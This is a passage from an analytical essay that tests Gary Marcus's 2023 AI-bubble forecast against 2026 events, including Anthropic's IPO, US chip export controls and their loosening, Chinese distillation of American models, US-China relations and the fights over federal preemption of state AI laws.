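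Marcus's mechanism did not predict an election result or a resignation. He can fairly answer that bubbles often burst after an outside shock, and that an industry dependent on one company's support is vulnerable to one. On that view, the events of November explain the timing of the fall and thin profits explain its steepness. But higher interest rates and fewer data centres would also hurt a sound industry with large building plans, so the fall alone cannot show whether this industry is sound.

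### Anthropic's share sale

A sharper test came on 19 November, three days after *Game over, man?*, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Marcus had written that selling such a speculative company during a crash "won't be easy", though he declined to predict the outcome. Anthropic had planned to raise up to $64.4 billion but raised about $81 billion, at $83 a share, in the largest such sale on record. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*, reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on a day when the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows.

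Some published valuations put Anthropic at $1.3 trillion at the IPO price of $83 a share, and others put it at $1.5 trillion. These figures imply about 15.7 billion and 18.1 billion shares, respectively. Most likely, the lower figure counts only existing shares and the higher one adds those that Anthropic will owe to employees and holders of convertible notes. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) must be using the higher share count, because it equates the opening price of $111.50 with a valuation of $2 trillion. By the same count, Anthropic ended the day at about $1.7 trillion.

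The sale counts against step 5 of the argument, at least for Anthropic. Google, Nvidia and other technology companies had committed another $26 billion of private investment, but the public offering raised three times as much. Smaller companies that rent out AI chips may depend on Nvidia far more. Marcus says Nvidia might now refuse to rescue one of them, Nscale.

The sale is weaker evidence about step 6. Investors had hoped for a $2 trillion valuation only weeks earlier, so confidence had already slipped. First-day gains can also disappear quickly. SpaceX's shares surged after its own record sale in June 2026 but fell below the offering price within weeks.

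### What is an undated forecast worth?

In November 2026 Marcus admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". He said he had always understood the economics, and that the difficulty was psychological because nobody could tell when investors would recognize the problem. This may be true, but it means that almost no evidence could count against the theory, since a fall in prices would show that investors had recognized the problem and a rise would show only that they had not done so yet.

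A forecast that shares will fall at some point deserves little credit, because technology shares fall by a tenth or more every few years. A stricter test is whether prices fall below their level at the time of the warning. The Nasdaq stood at about 13,600 in August 2023 and would have to fall another 44% from its level on 4 December to return there. OpenAI's valuation would have to fall by almost 98%. Both are possible, but so far investors who ignored the essay have done better than those who sold because of it.

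Marcus's deadline of the end of 2024 was clearly wrong, but some of his reasons were right. He correctly predicted that OpenAI's lead was vulnerable, that developers would cut prices and that profits would be scarce. He was wrong that price wars would keep revenue low. He could make the rest of his theory easier to test by saying in advance what would refute it, such as four consecutive quarters of operating profit at Anthropic.

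John Thornhill replied to the essay in 2023 that bubbles waste a lot of money but still leave lasting inventions behind, so even a crash would not settle his argument with Marcus. Marcus agrees with more of this than his headlines suggest, since he has repeatedly written that LLMs will survive. They differ over how much the spending will leave behind. Optimists compare data centres to the railways, whose tracks stayed useful after their first investors lost their money. Marcus objects that most chips lose their value as better ones appear. That is a good reason not to count the chips as a legacy, but it does not apply to the methods for building and using the models, which other companies can keep using even if the developers that paid for them go bankrupt.

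## Was policy built on a false premise?

A government that misjudges AI can provoke a rival or leave its citizens unprotected, whereas investors who misjudge it mostly lose their own money. Enough time has passed to check whether competition with China slowed American consumer protection, as Marcus believed. His fear of "needless" tension with China is harder to test, because the tension was needless only if the technology disappoints, and he gave the technology until August 2033 to prove itself.

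### What were the chip and investment limits for?

Marcus had two Biden administration measures in mind. The Commerce Department announced the first, export controls on chips, on 7 October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters would need a licence to send China the most powerful computing chips, parts for supercomputers and certain machines for making advanced chips. Americans would also need one to help some Chinese factories produce such chips. Officials said China used these technologies to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning, improve autonomous military systems and monitor its own citizens.

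None of these reasons depends on whether anyone makes money from chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly eight weeks after the announcement, so the controls cannot have been based on the excitement that Marcus was criticising. Officials also had a broader aim. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) recounts a briefing at which the bureau linked the rules to a remark by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, that America should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. But advanced chips have many uses besides generative AI, so a lead in them would be worth having even if chatbots failed.

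Biden signed the investment order on 9 August 2023, three days before Marcus's essay. The White House's *Executive Order 14105* (2023) required the Treasury to write rules banning some American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and requiring investors to report others. Biden argued that American investors bring managers, contacts and prestige as well as money, and that China passes civilian technology on to its armed forces. The order lists better weapons and code-breaking among the dangers. Donald Trump kept the order, and in August 2025 the White House (2025) extended the national emergency behind it, citing much the same reasons.

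So the policies that Marcus criticised needed a weaker premise than the one he attributed to governments. AI only had to be useful to an army or a spy agency, not "bigger than fire and electricity". The policies still depended on the technology, though, because withholding the chips gains America less if AI is too unreliable for military work.

### How did the chip rules change?

The United States has since both tightened and loosened its chip export controls. The Biden administration closed loopholes in October 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended controls on advanced chips far beyond China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) says the rule was meant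 to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. Four months later, Trump's officials said they would not enforce the rule's new requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended for a year a rule extending restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. A month later Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The H200 is powerful but a generation behind Nvidia's best. The bureau had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, but its *Revision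 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review.

A government convinced that AI would decide its contest with China would hardly let China buy those chips in exchange for a share of the revenue. Washington was evidently willing to give up some of its lead in exchange for money and calmer relations, contrary to Marcus's description of its priorities.

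The latest change went the other way. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies using American chips in other countries' data centres. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that data centres serving companies from China and some other countries must now identify their end users. Sellers also need new licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated aim of making it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train "advanced SI models", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence".

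In 2022 officials mostly talked about weapons and supercomputers, whereas the 2026 rule is about the AI models themselves. Marcus's description of policy built on the belief that AI would change the world therefore fits that rule better than the policies he was writing about.

Restricted chips have also reached China despite the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, measured by the power they draw. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting some of them. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November because of scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, but the company reinstated him the same month. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, fear of tension weakened the controls, the reverse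 of what worried Marcus.

Chinese developers can also learn from American models without owning the chips. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) cites an American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The weak moats that Marcus warned investors about are also a problem for governments,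 because a model that rivals can cheaply imitate is hard to keep from China as well as hard to profit from.

### Tension with China, and Taiwan

US-China relations in late 2026 are strained but fairly stable. Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year and expect to meet again in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January, and AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that analysts expect little from the next meeting beyond stability. Many of the disputes it describes have nothing to do with AI and would continue even if generative AI came to nothing. For example, the United States wants China to buy more farm goods, export more rare-earth minerals and release two detained Americans.

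The war in Taiwan that Marcus called possible has not happened. China's state news agency Xinhua reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that at the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that America does not support its independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwan's government had said hours earlier that the island was not the focus of the talks.

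Even if a war came, it would be hard to blame on AI, because China claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips. AI does make Taiwan more important, since it now makes most of the world's most advanced chips. This could make the island more tempting to seize, but it could also deter an attack, because fighting might destroy factories that both sides depend on.

Marcus also complained in 2023 that China was not "exactly being warm towards global cooperation". In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but so far that is only a statement of intent.

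### Did the race slow consumer protection?

American officials have openly used the race with China as an argument against regulation. The main fight has been over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that November. Trump backed them, writing on social media that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced the states' rules.

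In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, on the grounds that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that American companies needed to be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

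This is the "countervailing pressure" that Marcus described, but it is weaker evidence that the race with China caused the restraint. AI companies have commercial reasons to avoid 50 sets of state rules, and many Republicans would oppose those rules even if China had no AI industry. They may cite China because it helps them argue persuasively for something they already wanted.

The campaign also achieved less than its supporters hoped. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so preemption requires an act of Congress or a victory in court. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more six months after Trump's warning. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December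 2025.

Some protections did pass. Marcus wanted companies to disclose more about their data, and since January 2026 California has required generative AI developers to publish summaries of what they trained on. Another California law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint.

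Belief in powerful AI has also produced proposals for stricter rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." State laws on how businesses use AI might survive that wording. A safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models,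 and it would also override state laws.

Marcus expected governments that believed in the technology to be afraid to regulate it. These drafts show that the same belief can be a reason to regulate, because governments need the power to block a product only if it could do harm. But the drafts mainly address catastrophes, while Marcus was worried about privacy, bias and misinformation. The Senate draft could become law and still leave consumers with little help on those problems, especially if it displaced state rules that deal with them.

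Europe's experience suggests that rules can be delayed for other reasons. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025. That November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It argued mainly that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, though it also wanted to lighten the burden on European businesses. Competition played a part, but the late standards would have been a problem without it.

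### Can AI matter to governments if its makers lose money?

The best reply to Marcus's closing argument is that profit is a poor measure of strategic importance. He compares LLM makers to airlines, which have earned thin profits for decades, but governments still consider aircraft important in war.

Marcus could answer that he doubted the technology itself as well as its profits, and that an army has little use for a system that makes things up. This answer was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Clubic, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them, but at that rate, doubling the number of flaws doubles the number exploited. Hallucination is also less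 of a problem in finding flaws, because a researcher can test whether a reported flaw is real. A spy agency would want a model that can find them even if the company that built it never made a profit.

Governments also had to decide before they knew how capable AI would become. A precaution can be sensible even if the danger never arrives, just as fire insurance is not a mistake if the house doesn't burn down. Chip controls are worth their cost if

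*chance that AI proves decisive × loss the controls would prevent > economic cost + (added chance of war × damage from war)*

Suppose a country would lose 100 units by losing the race, the controls would prevent half of that loss, and AI has a 20% chance of proving decisive. The expected benefit of the controls is then 10. If they reduce trade by 3 and add one percentage point to the chance of a war that would do 500 units of damage, the total expected harm is 8, so they are worth having. If they add two points, the harm rises to 13, which exceeds the benefit. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the answer depends on a small change in the risk of war, which nobody can measure. Smuggling and distillation also weaken the case for the controls by reducing the loss that the controls prevent.

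Planning under uncertainty therefore justifies preparing for powerful AI, but it equally justifies taking seriously the unlikely war Marcus raises, so it doesn't automatically favour the hawks. It also gives little reason to neglect privacy or bias, since a more capable technology can do consumers more harm. AI safety talks like those Xi proposed are easier to defend than chip controls, because little is lost if the technology disappoints and they could lower the risk of conflict if it doesn't.
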